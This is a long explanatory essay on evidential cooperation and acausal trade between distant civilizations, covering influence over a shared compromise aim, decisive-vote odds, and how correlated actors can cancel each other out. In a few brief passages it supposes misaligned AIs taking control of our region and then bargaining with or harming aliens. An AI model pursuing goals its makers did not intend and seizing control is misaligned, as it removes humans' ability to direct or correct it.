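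The gamble disappears if galaxies differ enough in what they are good for. Alice's universe switched from diamonds to widgets when the weight on widgets passed 0.75, while Bob's switched at 0.25. If the switching points of the million billion galaxies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shifting the weight by one part in 100 million switches about 10 million galaxies.

Linear utility also allows an exception to the rule that a shared aim never increases our influence. Suppose 95 per cent of our own values favour mathematics. Acting alone, we would fill our region with mathematics both before and after a 1 per cent shift in those values, so the shift would have no effect. But if we have no idea which side leads among all the participants, the same shift has an expected effect of up to 10 million galaxies through the shared aim.

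### The chance of casting a decisive vote

With linear utility and identical galaxies, our influence depends on how likely a near tie is. Philosophers and political scientists have debated the same problem in elections, where one vote rarely changes the outcome but could affect everyone. Zach Barnett (2020) points out in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that the chance of casting the deciding vote falls as the number of citizens grows, but the total benefit at stake rises. The expected benefit of voting can therefore stay about the same in elections of any size, just as *N* cancels out of δ*R*.

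Estimates of that chance vary enormously. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) gives the classic calculation, which assumes that everyone else votes as if by tossing a fair coin. With *N* voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is then about √(2/π*N*), or 1 in 1,250 for a million voters. If a million civilizations chose between mathematics and gardens in this way, one that switched sides completely would redirect 800 billion galaxies on average, 800 times as many as it controls.

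Now suppose each civilization has a 50.5 per cent chance of choosing mathematics. With a million civilizations, the expected lead for mathematics is ten times the typical random variation, and the chance of a tie is below one in 10²⁴. The civilization that switches sides then redirects much less than one galaxy on average. In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the same effect in a US presidential election, where changing the assumed probability from 50 to 50.5 per cent lowers the chance of a decisive vote from roughly one in the square root of the number of voters to about 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹.

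Ord considers both estimates poor because they assume that we know the exact probability of each vote. The lower one also fits poorly with history. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, was decided by a single vote. If we are unsure whether the probability is nearer 40 or 60 per cent, the chance of a decisive vote is again on the order of 1 in *N*. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance is 5 in *N*, and our 1 per cent shift would redirect about 50 million galaxies on average.

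Ord also derives a minimum for the chance of a tie, assuming only that the probability distribution over possible vote shares has a single peak. On at least one side of the halfway point, outcomes then never become less likely as they approach a tie. If the underdog has a probability *p* of winning, the chance of a tie is therefore at least 2*p*/*N*. The same argument applies to the margin between gardens and mathematics. If the side more likely to be behind has a 10 per cent chance of being ahead, our shift redirects at least 2 million galaxies on average.

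Barnett gets a minimum five times as high, 10*p*/*N*, by also assuming that a favourite who fails to win a majority has at least an even chance of coming within ten percentage points of the opponent. The evidence is that favourites who lost US Senate races between 2010 and 2018 came that close about 92 per cent of the time. We have no comparable record for civilizations, so only Ord's weaker minimum applies to them.

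Liron and Enoch (2023) object in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem* that even that minimum could fail, because the distribution may have two peaks. In one of their examples, 4 per cent of voters do whatever a guru tells them. The favourite will get about 52 per cent of the vote if the guru stays loyal and about 48 per cent if he changes his mind, but is unlikely to get 50 per cent either way.

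The values of civilizations could easily follow the same pattern. Perhaps one set of goals is far ahead if most civilizations keep control of their AIs, and another is far ahead if most lose control. We could then have no idea which set is ahead and still be confident that the margin is large. Our expected influence might be far below 10 million galaxies, even if everyone registered our shift. Treating all margins as equally likely is just a way to represent ignorance, and we have no evidence that it is correct.

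### Unequal civilizations and single people

A participant's influence also changes if its weight is out of proportion to its resources. If everyone registers the shift and resources follow weights, the amount redirected is δ times the participant's weight times the total resources. In the example with 120 units, B brought 10 units and A brought 90. A 1 per cent shift in the values of either would redirect these amounts:

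| Rule | Shift in A's values | Shift in B's values |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Equal split | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Nash bargaining | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| In proportion to resources | 1.08 | 0.12 |

Weak civilizations therefore gain most from equal weights. Suppose our civilization never controls more than one galaxy, but its values count as much as those of each of a million others that control a billion galaxies each. A 1 per cent shift in our values would then redirect about 10 million galaxies, compared with a hundredth of a galaxy if we acted alone. Richer civilizations would have the same reason as the millionaire to refuse equal weights. If weights were proportional to resources, the same shift would redirect only about a hundredth of a galaxy.

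One person can usually change a civilization's values only slightly. If ten billion people have an equal say in what our civilization wants, one person's complete change of mind shifts its values by one part in ten billion. In the original example, if every participant registered that shift, it would redirect a tenth of a galaxy, which is at least ten billion stars if the galaxy is like ours. If only our own region registered it, it would redirect about 10,000 stars.

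Ord treats elections with constituencies in the same way, multiplying the chance that a voter decides the constituency by the chance that the constituency decides the nation. Suppose there are a million civilizations of ten billion people each, and the chance of being decisive at each level is exactly one divided by the number of voters at that level. A person then has one chance in 10¹⁶ of deciding how a million billion galaxies are used, which again averages a tenth of a galaxy.

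People who design an AI that comes to control our region could have much larger shares. If a thousand of them had an equal say in its values, each could redirect up to a million galaxies by completely changing their mind. All these figures are large mainly because they assume one civilization controls a billion galaxies. The designers would have the same influence even if no other civilizations existed.

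### Better use of the same galaxies

Counting galaxies leaves out the gains from trade. Cooperation gave Alice and Bob three times as many widgets and diamonds as they could have made for themselves. If participants plant our gardens in the most suitable galaxies, redirecting the same number of galaxies can produce more gardens.

Oesterheld has estimated that acting on ECL is worth about as much, by Oesterheld's own values, as multiplying one's resources, and those of correlated agents who share one's values, by 1.5 to 5. If the same multiplier applies to whatever a change of values redirects, and there are many participants, our influence through the shared aim would exceed our influence alone when *q* is above two-thirds at the low end of the range, or above one-fifth at the high end. These thresholds are rough, because the average gain from cooperating may differ from the gain on the next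 few galaxies.

Lukas Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* gives a similar range, 1.5 to 10, but for work to make misaligned AIs, whose goals are not what people intended, behave better towards distant civilizations. Such work could be very valuable to those civilizations without changing what any of them aims at.

The multiplier could also be close to 1. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate mainly with others who share their values, ECL would give us few gains from trade.

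### Is giving up local control a poor trade?

In the 2012 discussion of updateless AIs, one commenter complained that an AI would give up influence over its own area for a tiny share of control over the global utility function. Someone replied that this outcome had seemed absurd at first but might be the best possible, and asked what was wrong with it.

Having only a small share of the influence is not a loss in itself, since a millionth of the say over a million equal regions is worth as much as the whole say over one. Oesterheld makes a calculation with the same structure. Suppose *n* agents, whose choices are perfectly correlated, each give a benefit *b* to *k* randomly chosen members of the group. Each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of helping you, and there are *n* of them, so you can expect to receive *kb* however large the group is. If each agent helps just one other, you gain as long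 as agents can do more for one another than for themselves. Treutlein adds that when there are many players, nearly all of a player's expected utility comes from what the others do.

In the commenter's worst case, two species find each other abhorrent, and each species' AI agrees to wipe out its own makers to please the other side. But if both species would rather survive than see the other destroyed, this deal leaves both worse off, so neither AI has a reason to accept it.

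The complaint is stronger for participants who care most about their own surroundings. Suppose Alice values a widget in her own universe *h* times as much as one in Bob's. By herself she makes 100 widgets, worth 100*h* to her, while the trade gets her 300 in Bob's universe, worth 300. If *h* is more than 3, she should refuse.

However, the compromise utility function can include that preference. If Bob feels the same way about diamonds and *h* is above 3, the equally weighted sum is highest when each makes what they want at home. The commenter proposed a similar arrangement, in which AIs would give up influence over faraway places because their inhabitants care more about them. If participants' values are mostly local in this way, the shared aim will leave most of our region to us. A change in our local values can then redirect resources here even if no one else notices the change.

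A civilization that joins gives up some freedom to change its mind. If it always wants mathematics, and the others correctly expect civilizations like it to want mathematics, it can do very well even if they know nothing else about it. But suppose 1 per cent of its values later shifts to gardens. Acting alone, it could have given gardens 10 million of its own galaxies. If it keeps to the shared aim and nobody else takes the shift into account, gardens get 10 galaxies, and the other participants keep proving theorems that it now wants less.

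### Unknown and infinite numbers

We don't know the number of participants, *N*, but this matters only if some of them fail to register our shift. If they all register it, *N* cancels out. If none do, our influence is δ*R*/*N*, and even a small chance that *N* is low can dominate the average. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance of a million participants and a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. Our own region would redirect 10 galaxies in the first case and 100,000 in the second, so the average is about 1,010, almost all of it from the unlikely case.

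If the universe is infinite and participants are spread throughout it, *N* is infinite. The shift in the shared aim, δ/*N*, is then zero, while the resources that aim governs are infinite, so their product is undefined. Participants also can't have equal weights that sum to one, because infinitely many equal weights add up to infinity if each is positive and to zero if each is zero.

If everyone registers the shift, the result is δ*R* for any finite number of participants, so it stays at δ*R* as the number grows. But this limit depends on adding participants one by one, with equal weights at each step, and we can't infer from it what weights an infinite group would use.

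One remedy is to give each region a *measure*, a positive number for how much the region counts, with all the measures adding up to 1. For example, a region might count for more if a shorter computer program can pick it out. Let our region's measure be μ, and suppose that measure determines both a participant's weight and how much its resources count. If we acted alone, our shift would redirect δ*R* of resources, which count as μδ*R*. Through the shared aim, it would redirect a fraction μδ of everyone's resources. Everyone's resources count as *R* in total, so that fraction counts as μδ*R*. The two effects are still equal, but their size depends on μ, and therefore on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

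Participants could instead base the weights on the proportion of civilizations that hold each value, measured over larger and larger volumes of space. One civilization would then have exactly zero influence over the shared aim, because changing one member of an infinite population doesn't alter any proportion. Similarly, half of all whole numbers are even, and replacing one even number with an odd one doesn't change that. A civilization that could have redirected 10 million galaxies by acting alone would redirect none through its influence on the shared aim.

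Oesterheld expects a solution to the problems of infinite ethics to preserve most conclusions drawn from finite cases. Treutlein finds that plausible for infinite utilities but worries more about assuming a finite number of agents, because there may well be a continuum of agents and value systems. Grouping similar ones might approximately recover the finite model, or the general case might raise entirely new problems.

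The argument for cooperating could still hold under such grouping, because it requires only groups of agents with different values who can benefit one another. But a single civilization may have no influence, because one member can't change the size of an infinite group. If the shared aim depends on proportions, it will change only if some fixed proportion of all civilizations change their values together.

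## Do similar actors elsewhere multiply the influence or cancel it?

Many civilizations could change their values together if the actors who cause the changes make decisions in similar ways. Suppose one civilization in a thousand contains actors who decide as we do, and they shift their own civilization's values by 1 per cent in the same direction. If every civilization's values count equally towards the shared aim, that aim moves by one part in 100,000, whether there are a million civilizations or infinitely many. But actors who reason alike can want opposite things, and then their efforts may cancel.

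### What a correlated group can do

In Oesterheld's calculation about perfectly correlated agents, each can expect *k*bₒ if they all give a benefit of bₒ to *k* random members of the group. Suppose each could instead produce a gain of bᵤ for its own values. Helping others is then better whenever

*k*bₒ > bᵤ.

An agent's own values therefore get no priority over anyone else's.

Oesterheld admits that the assumptions behind this are unrealistic. They are that all the agents face exactly the same choice, that what happens elsewhere matters equally to each of them, and that we can compare one agent's gains with another's. He also assumes that the agents' goals are unrelated, so that helping one agent makes no difference, on average, to the rest. This last assumption fails when the agents are competing over what everyone should value.

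Even weak correlations can give us a lot of influence if there are enough similar agents. Suppose 99.99 per cent of agents make this decision in ways unrelated to ours, but the rest number a billion, and our cooperating raises each one's chance of cooperating by 1 percentage point. We can then expect 10 million more cooperators. If these small chances are largely independent of each other, we can also be confident of getting roughly that many. But if they all depend on one unknown, such as whether evidential reasoning works between strangers, we might have a 1 per cent chance of influencing all billion agents and otherwise influence none.

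Oesterheld doesn't apply this to changes in the shared aim, but it is easy to extend. If *M* actors in different civilizations each shift their civilization's values by δ in the same direction, the shared aim moves by *M*δ/*N*. In the earlier example, with a million participants that each control a billion galaxies, a 1 per cent shift in one civilization's values redirected up to 10 million galaxies. A thousand such shifts would redirect up to 10 billion. If our decision to make such a shift raises by only one percentage point the chance that each of the other 999 actors does the same, we should expect about ten extra shifts. Together with ours, they would redirect about 110 million galaxies.

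Similar actors multiply the influence because their choices are correlated, not because they share an aim. Without a shared aim, the same actors would redirect the same number of galaxies in their own regions. But others are more likely to register a shift made by a group than one made by a single civilization. Even participants who rely on statistics might predict a change that many civilizations at our stage make.

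### Pulling on the same rope

Oesterheld thinks efforts to change values often won't add up in this way. Suppose you care more about suffering than most people do, and your civilization's concern for suffering is about average. You would like to pull your civilization towards your view, even if it then cared less about nature or happiness. But if you decide to do that, people elsewhere who care less than average about suffering are more likely to pull their civilizations the other way. Oesterheld concludes that ECL recommends against shifting concern from other cooperators' values to your own.

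The same thing can happen with gardens and mathematics. Suppose 200 actors, each in a different one of the million civilizations, can shift their civilization's values by 1 per cent. Half want more weight on gardens and half want more on mathematics. If they all push for what they want, the first half moves the shared aim by 100δ/*N* towards gardens, the second half moves it back by the same amount, and they have all wasted their effort. If all 200 had wanted gardens, they would have moved the aim by two parts in a million and redirected 2 billion galaxies.

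Oesterheld's answer to a similar idea suggests that a garden lover can't escape this by treating her decision as a decision to promote gardens and expecting similar actors to promote gardens too. In his example, a player in the donation game called Dennis would do best if everyone followed the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But Dennis likes this rule only because it benefits him, so his adopting it is no evidence that anyone else will. At most, it is evidence that a player called Dana will want an exception for Dana.

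We rely on this principle all the time. If Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it, we expect Bob, who has hurt his left arm, to bandage his left arm, because we understand that Anna chose the arm that was hurt. Similarly, if a woman promotes gardens because she wants them, her choice is evidence that others will promote what *they* want.

Nguyen and Aldred apply similar reasoning to someone who fears that cooperation between distant civilizations is bad for her values overall. She might decide to cooperate only if more cooperation would serve her values. Agents with opposite values who follow the same rule will reach the opposite answer and keep cooperating. She would then suffer the harm she feared and get none of the benefits of taking part.

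### When the sides are uneven

Whether opposing pushes cancel exactly depends on how hard each actor pushes. If everyone pushes in proportion to the distance between their own values and the average, the pushes cancel, because deviations above and below an average always sum to zero. If everyone pushes equally hard, the result depends on how many actors are on each side.

Suppose nine of ten correlated actors want slightly more weight on gardens than the average and one wants far less. If they all push equally hard, the shared aim moves towards gardens by the equivalent of eight pushes. For each of the nine, deciding to push is evidence that eight others will push the same way and one will push against them. For the tenth, it is evidence that nine others will push against her, so she would do better not to push. Under ECL, people with unusual concerns could therefore lose the most by trying,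 even though they might think their efforts matter most because nobody nearby is making them.

For any value we might promote, we don't know whether most actors favor it more or less than average, so promoting it is as likely to be evidence of a loss as of a gain.

Oesterheld makes an exception for civilizations whose values are far from the average among cooperators. Cooperators there may do some good by moving their civilization's values towards that average. Utilitarians, for example, care only about welfare, while most cooperators presumably care about many other things too. Oesterheld therefore thinks it would be good to persuade utilitarians to give those things some weight, although it isn't clear which things or how much. Such changes serve the compromise as a whole, so other cooperators have no reason to resist them.

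However, they don't necessarily change the shared aim. Suppose nine civilizations devote 5 per cent of their concern to suffering and a tenth devotes 55 per cent, so the average is 10 per cent. If each closes a fifth of its gap to the average, the nine rise to 6 per cent and the tenth falls to 46 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent, so the shared aim is the same as before, although regions that weren't yet following it will now use their resources in a way that suits it better.

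### Could cooperating make others defect?

In the tug-of-war, the actors' decisions are positively correlated because they all decide to push, though in different directions. Negatively correlated decisions would be a separate problem, because our cooperating would be evidence that others will defect.

Oesterheld finds it implausible that agents' decisions about ECL are negatively correlated. Suppose you think about 0.1 per cent of the evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and you then learn that one of them, picked at random, does. You would raise your estimate slightly, whereas if that agent's decision were negatively correlated with the others', you should lower it. Evolution may have produced a few agents that reason as we do and then do the opposite, but probably not many.

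An agent might try to make its decisions negatively correlated with everyone else's, so that it could defect and make them cooperate. It would apparently have to find out what the others had decided and do the opposite, which would also commit it to cooperating if they defected. If its decisions were positively correlated with theirs to begin with, its choice to rewrite itself would be evidence that they were rewriting themselves too.

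There is also a mathematical limit on negative correlation. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing, so three agents can't all be opposites of one another. Oesterheld makes this precise by counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0 and looking at *covariance*, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For two such choices, it can be anything from −1/4 to 1/4. Among *n* agents, the average covariance between pairs can still be as high as 1/4, but it can't be lower than

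−1/(4(*n* − 1)).

When many agents each choose whether to cooperate, the average covariance between pairs of their choices can't be far below zero, because the variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative. With a million agents, the minimum average is about −0.00000025.

If all the agents are equally likely to cooperate, the limit means that the average agent's cooperation can be evidence of up to *n* − 1 more cooperators elsewhere, but of at most one fewer. Oesterheld tentatively suggests that we should therefore plan as if positive correlations dominate, because our choice would otherwise make so little difference. This argument wouldn't hold if we were unusual among the agents, and Oesterheld isn't sure that it works at all.

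The same limit applies to the tug-of-war, although Oesterheld doesn't draw this conclusion. If everyone is equally likely to push and pushes equally hard, the average actor's push can be evidence of at most one more push by others against it than for it. So exact cancellation is the worst case for the average actor. The woman with nine opponents does worse than this average, although her opponents do much better.

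### Influence that nobody can use

We may correlate with far more actors than we can deliberately influence. Nguyen and Aldred, who call evidential influence "acausal influence", distinguish the total amount we have from the part we can use to further our goals. Suppose a man gives money to charity out of kindness, and this is evidence that many kind people elsewhere do the same. If he lets that evidence affect his decision, he is no longer deciding as those people do, because they have never thought about it. His decision is then plausibly evidence only about others who also reason about evidential influence.

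This distinction reduces *M*, the number of actors who would push along with us. A woman who promotes gardens because she loves them may be one of a vast number of similar campaigners. If she does it to move the shared aim, the relevant group is people who have heard of the shared aim and taken the idea seriously, and very few people on Earth have. A large universe could still contain an enormous number of them, but the effect on the shared aim depends on what fraction of all civilizations they can shift.

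The distinction also limits what anyone can achieve by not trying to influence the shared aim. Most attempts to influence it presumably come from actors who know nothing about ECL, and they will continue whatever we decide. Our decision to refrain is evidence of restraint only among those who have considered the same argument.

Merely having certain values isn't a way of using evidential influence either. Oesterheld discusses a puzzle in which people with a certain gene tend both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers carriers' death rate from 99 to 89 per cent, but chewers die more often overall because so many of them have the gene. It would be a mistake to give up gum in the hope of not having the gene, because the correlation comes from the gene's effect on behaviour, not from similar reasoning. Someone who gives up gum after reading the research learns nothing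 about her genes by doing so.

The fact that we want gardens may likewise be evidence that species with a similar history want them. But we already know what we want, and deciding not to promote gardens wouldn't be evidence that those species want them any less.

### If we correlate mainly with people who agree with us

The cancellation argument assumes that our decisions are as much evidence about our opponents' decisions as about our allies'. That assumption is false if DiGiovanni is right that agents' decisions correlate mainly with those of agents who share their values. DiGiovanni's doubts about ECL apply to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences.

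In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (short for "cause prioritization", or deciding which problems to work on), Jim argues for a similar conclusion. For two agents' decisions to correlate, the agents need to accept compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. Jim thinks agents usually meet these conditions because they share something in their origins, such as genes or experiences, that also shapes their values. Similarly, when two animals look and behave exactly alike, it is more often because they are related than because they evolved separately towards the same form.

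Jim also thinks these correlations are fragile. Alice's decision after lunch might differ from the one she would have made before lunch, because her mood or who told her about the problem could affect it. But we would still bet on Alice before lunch to match her decision over a stranger from another part of the universe. Jim wrote this in 2023 and warns that it may overstate the case and no longer reflect Jim's views.

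Oesterheld considered a version of this objection in 2017 and was sceptical of it. An agent can use evidential decision theory with almost any values and many ways of estimating probabilities, so a very wide range of minds should be able to share it. Jim replies that sharing a decision theory isn't enough to make two decisions correlate.

Even if Jim is right about individual agents, strangers could matter more in total. Suppose there are a billion strangers for every near-copy of Alice, and her choice shifts the near-copy's chance of cooperating by 50 percentage points. The strangers then matter more if her choice shifts each one's chance by more than 50 billionths of a percentage point. The comparison depends on the ratio of strangers to near-copies and on how much evidence her choice gives about each group. A larger universe doesn't favour strangers by itself, because it contains more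 of both.

Nguyen and Aldred are hopeful about strangers because they think the basic decision is abstract. Many different agents could consider committing to help everyone who takes part in ECL, and all would be in a fairly similar position when they did. One commenter replied that intending to help is not the same as helping. When an agent has to give something up, it will face a particular choice in particular circumstances, and its decision may be evidence only about agents in similar circumstances.

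This disagreement affects the tug-of-war. If the garden lover is answering the general question of whether people should push for their own values, her answer is evidence about both garden lovers and mathematics lovers. If she is deciding whether to support a particular garden campaign, her decision may be evidence mostly about other garden lovers.

Suppose 10,000 actors elsewhere want more weight on gardens and 10,000 want less, and each can shift their civilization's values by 1 per cent. If our decision to push raises the chance that each ally pushes by two percentage points, we would expect 200 extra pushes for gardens. The table shows what happens as our decision becomes weaker evidence about our opponents. The last column shows how valuable a project that both sides like must be, compared with one successful push, for us to prefer it. It assumes that everyone could work on the project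 instead of pushing, and that our choosing it would be evidence about the same number of actors.

| Rise in each opponent's chance of pushing | Extra pushes for and against gardens | Galaxies redirected to gardens | The project is better if it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 200 and 200 | 0 | anything at all |
| 1 point | 200 and 100 | 1 billion | more than a third of a push |
| 0 points | 200 and 0 | 2 billion | more than a whole push |

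The figures are invented and leave out our own push, but they show how DiGiovanni's claim would weaken the cancellation argument. If we correlated only with people who share our values, their pushes would add to ours, and any opponents who pushed the other way would do so whether or not we pushed.

Cooperating can still be worthwhile under a moderate bias of this kind. In an example from Nguyen and Aldred, an agent has twice as much influence over those who share its values as over those who don't, but cooperating produces three times as much value as not cooperating. The agent therefore still gets about 1.5 times as much value by cooperating. The bias is also two to one in the middle row of the table. Pushing achieves something there, but a project that both sides like could easily achieve more.

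Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to DiGiovanni. Treutlein (2018) had already offered three wagers for letting ECL affect what we do in *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality*, and Jim thinks there may be a similar wager for assuming that we correlate with agents whose values differ from ours. The argument would presumably be that our choices matter much more if such correlations exist, so we should act as though they do. Jim adds that Lukas Gloor raised some seemingly compelling objections to Treutlein's wager in comments on an old document. Anyone who accepts the wager also has to take the tug-of-war seriously, since the correlations that make cooperation worthwhile also make opponents push back.

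The question may stay open for some time. When linking to the critique, DiGiovanni wrote that it "basically holds up" but didn't consider it that important compared with other topics. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published much of the research on ECL. The center's *Overview* of that research says the subject is not currently one of its priorities.

If DiGiovanni's claim is true of superintelligences as well as of us, ECL is unlikely to produce a shared aim for our allies to influence. The shared aim would have to come from acausal trade, which doesn't depend on similarity. Our allies' efforts to influence it could then add to ours without provoking any from our opponents, but our allies' efforts would change what other participants do only if those participants predicted them.

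## What could be done with such influence, and should anyone want it?

Nobody seems to recommend changing the shared aim for its own sake. Writers who draw practical conclusions from ECL mostly suggest ways our region could better serve the values of distant participants. Only some of these suggestions would also change what the participants aim at.

### Which acts change the aim?

Oesterheld recommends moral reflection, moral pluralism and more "causal cooperation", meaning ordinary cooperation between people who can affect one another. He also wants our descendants, including any AIs, to reason well enough about decision theory to practise ECL. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, adds that we should care more about how AIs built here treat alien civilizations. Neither writer asks which of these acts would change the shared aim. Since that aim is a weighted sum of participants' values,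 changing a participant's values alters it, and adding a participant may too, but getting better at maximizing the sum does not.

| Act | Does it change the shared aim? | Does it help our region serve the aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the values of an AI that will take part | Yes | Not by itself |
| Getting people or AIs to take part | Yes, if only participants' values count | Yes |
| Encouraging moral reflection | Only if it changes what we want far away | Only if it brings us closer to the aim |
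| Encouraging moral pluralism | Slightly, in the same way | Yes |
| Promoting ordinary cooperation | No | Yes |
| Finding out what others want | No | Yes |
| Making AIs treat aliens better | Only if it changes what the AIs want | Yes |

Even where the answer in the middle column is yes, other participants have to register the change before they will act on it.

Oesterheld illustrates ordinary cooperation with two groups on Earth in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. A bystander who shares neither group's goals would normally have no reason to get involved. But if both sets of goals are equally common among participants elsewhere, she should care about the total, which is 4 if both groups cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. She therefore has reason to persuade either group to cooperate.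 A group that adopted ECL would also care about the total, and would cooperate even with a rival that had never heard of ECL. If the game repeats, though, unconditional cooperation would make it best for the rival to defect every time, so the group should still punish defection to some extent.

The case for moral reflection is less clear. Oesterheld thinks agents more often want others to act on considered values than on unconsidered ones, and he would benefit if more people thought about whether insects suffer. But some people favour reflection only because they expect it to prove them right, and they can't all be correct. Debate can also push people's views further apart, and nobody knows whether reflection would bring human values closer to those of other participants.

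Pluralism means caring about several things instead of one. If everyone here cared about both welfare and art, they would have less to fight over than if half cared only about welfare and half only about art, and they would serve the compromise better. Oesterheld makes a related argument for concerns that many participants share, such as justice. A distant participant has no reason of its own to prefer Japan to the United States, and national or religious loyalties often have about as many opponents as supporters, so they may cancel out when all participants' values are added together.

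Oesterheld puts most hope in AI. One option is to tell an AI to identify the participants, work out what they want and combine their goals. But if ECL turned out to be a mistake, that AI would serve aliens and get nothing in return. Oesterheld sees several advantages in instead building an AI with a good decision theory, which could correct our errors and decide for itself whether to cooperate. He can imagine work towards this being among the most effective things altruists have considered.

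People would still have to choose the AI's own values, which is the most direct way to change the shared aim. Because the number of participants cancels out, Oesterheld expects choosing those values well to be at least as effective as it would be without a shared aim. His one reservation is that if every civilization's AI ended up wanting paperclips, the AIs might recognize that other values originally had all the power and give those values more weight. He calls this an intuition rather than an argument. If he is right, an AI's makers would keep some influence over the shared aim even after failing to give the AI the values they intended.

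### How much more should we care about aliens?

Finnveden would leave most questions about ECL to our successors, who will know more about other participants and will decide how to use distant resources. The urgent task is to avoid mistakes that would bind our successors. People might make rash commitments for fear that someone else will commit first. An AI might also learn too much about what others do before it knows how to handle such information, and so lose its evidential influence. Finnveden suggests that it may be better if early AIs don't think about these subjects until they and we are more competent.

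Finnveden estimates that ECL makes some work on misaligned AIs 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. If such an AI took control here, it might still bargain with aliens instead of fighting them. People could make that more likely, for example by not giving it spiteful goals, but most of the benefit would go to the aliens.

Finnveden's model starts with *f*, the average overlap between other civilizations' values and ours. It is 1 if we care as much about their getting what they want as about getting what we want, and 0 if we don't care at all about their getting what they want. Without ECL, a benefit of one unit to a random civilization is worth *f* to us, so we should provide it unless we could benefit our own values by more than *f* instead.

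With ECL, our choice is also evidence about civilizations that face similar choices. If we help ourselves, we should expect more of them to help themselves, which is good for us only to the extent that they share our values. If we help a random civilization, we should expect more of them to do that too, and each such act is worth *f* to us on average, whoever performs it. Working this through, ECL multiplies the value of helping a random civilization by

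1 + (*b*/*a*) × (1 − *f*)/*f*.

Here *a* is how strongly our choice correlates, on average, with the choices of civilizations that share our values, and *b* is the same for those that don't.

Finnveden gives a one-in-three chance that our values will turn out to be fairly simple, such as wanting pleasure, and guesses that a third of evolved civilizations would then share them. If our values are complicated instead, we would care about benefits to others a tenth as much as about benefits to ourselves. These guesses make *f* about 18 per cent. Finnveden also guesses that we correlate a third as strongly with civilizations that don't share our values as with those that do, so *b*/*a* is one third. The multiplier is about 2.5. Without ECL, we should give a random civilization one unit of benefit only if the most we could give ourselves instead was 0.18 units, and ECL raises that threshold to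 0.45.

Finnveden calls these inputs terrible and offers the range of 1.5 to 10 as a guess at where more thought would lead. The formula gives 10 if *f* is 10 per cent and we correlate equally with everyone. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, *b* is close to zero and the formula gives almost exactly 1. A large multiplier can also be misleading. If *f* were only 1 per cent, the multiplier would be 34, but helping aliens would have been worth very little before it was applied.

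The same reasoning could change how much effort people put into reducing suffering. Suppose ten times as many actors share our dislike of suffering as share our idea of a good future, but they correlate with us half as strongly. Finnveden calculates that work against suffering would then become five times as valuable. This would change what we do for the other participants without changing what they want.

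ECL might also slightly weaken the case for preventing human extinction from causes other than AI, because aliens might use some of the space we left empty. Finnveden once estimated that about a third of the space we could reach before aliens would stay empty without us, and puts the chance that no other intelligent species would evolve on Earth after us at perhaps one in three. Together, these figures imply that about a tenth of the space would go unused. So even someone who came to care about aliens as much as about us would still value preventing our extinction about a tenth as much as before. Finnveden doesn't consider the shared aim here, but if that aim sums only the values of participants, extinction could also remove ours from it.

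### If reflection doesn't bring agreement

Compromise matters more if reflection won't lead everyone to the same values. Cotton-Barratt was fairly hopeful that it would, at least for a fair share of minds. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill are much less hopeful. People today agree that health and wealth are valuable, but both are useful for almost any goal. Once people have all they can use, they will have to decide what they want for its own sake. A life designed for the most pleasure might be one long, uniform bliss with hardly any preferences to satisfy, so someone who cares about satisfying preferences would not choose it.

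People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more. Two people who leave the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but they could be very far apart after 100 miles.

The main argument considers both sides of the dispute about moral truth. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, they may well seem alien to most people. People might learn them and not care, or avoid learning them for fear of having to act on them. If no such truths exist, people will reflect from different starting points and in different ways, with nothing to make their views converge. Even two people who decided to create as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are happiest and which sort of brain or machine produces them most efficiently.

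But Cotton-Barratt was asking only for approximate agreement. Forethought asks whether most people with power would agree so closely, and care so much, that they would achieve most of the value the future could have. Small disagreements could prevent that. Both could therefore be right. Participants would then start with similar values but still have something to bargain over.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think compromise is the most likely way to a very good future, but they don't expect it to work for every kind of value. If most people want a pleasant Milky Way and a few want to fill every other galaxy with happiness, both groups can have nearly everything they want. Compromise is less promising if every group values each extra galaxy as much as the last and has its own very particular use for it. Similar values can even make compromise harder. Two people who want to devote the universe to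 worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Threats could also destroy much of the value of bargaining.

### A million galaxy owners

People who value every galaxy equally can still gain a lot by cooperating if they all care even a little about the same thing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill hers with simulations of herself or with a common good that everyone values, such as happy and flourishing people. She values simulations of herself 1,000 times as much as the common good, and hardly values simulations of the other owners at all.

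If a galaxy of the common good is worth 1 to each owner and her own simulations are worth 1,000, an owner who acts alone makes simulations. If all the owners switch to the common good, each gets a million galaxies of it, worth 1,000,000 to her. Each is then a thousand times better off, although none cares enough about the common good to make it alone.

Each owner would still prefer to make simulations while the others switch. Governments deal with this problem by taxing people, and Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts could replace taxes. An owner who expected others to offer her a contract might alter herself to stop caring about the common good, so that the others would leave her out and provide it themselves. But every owner has the same incentive, and if they all did this, nobody would be left to contribute.

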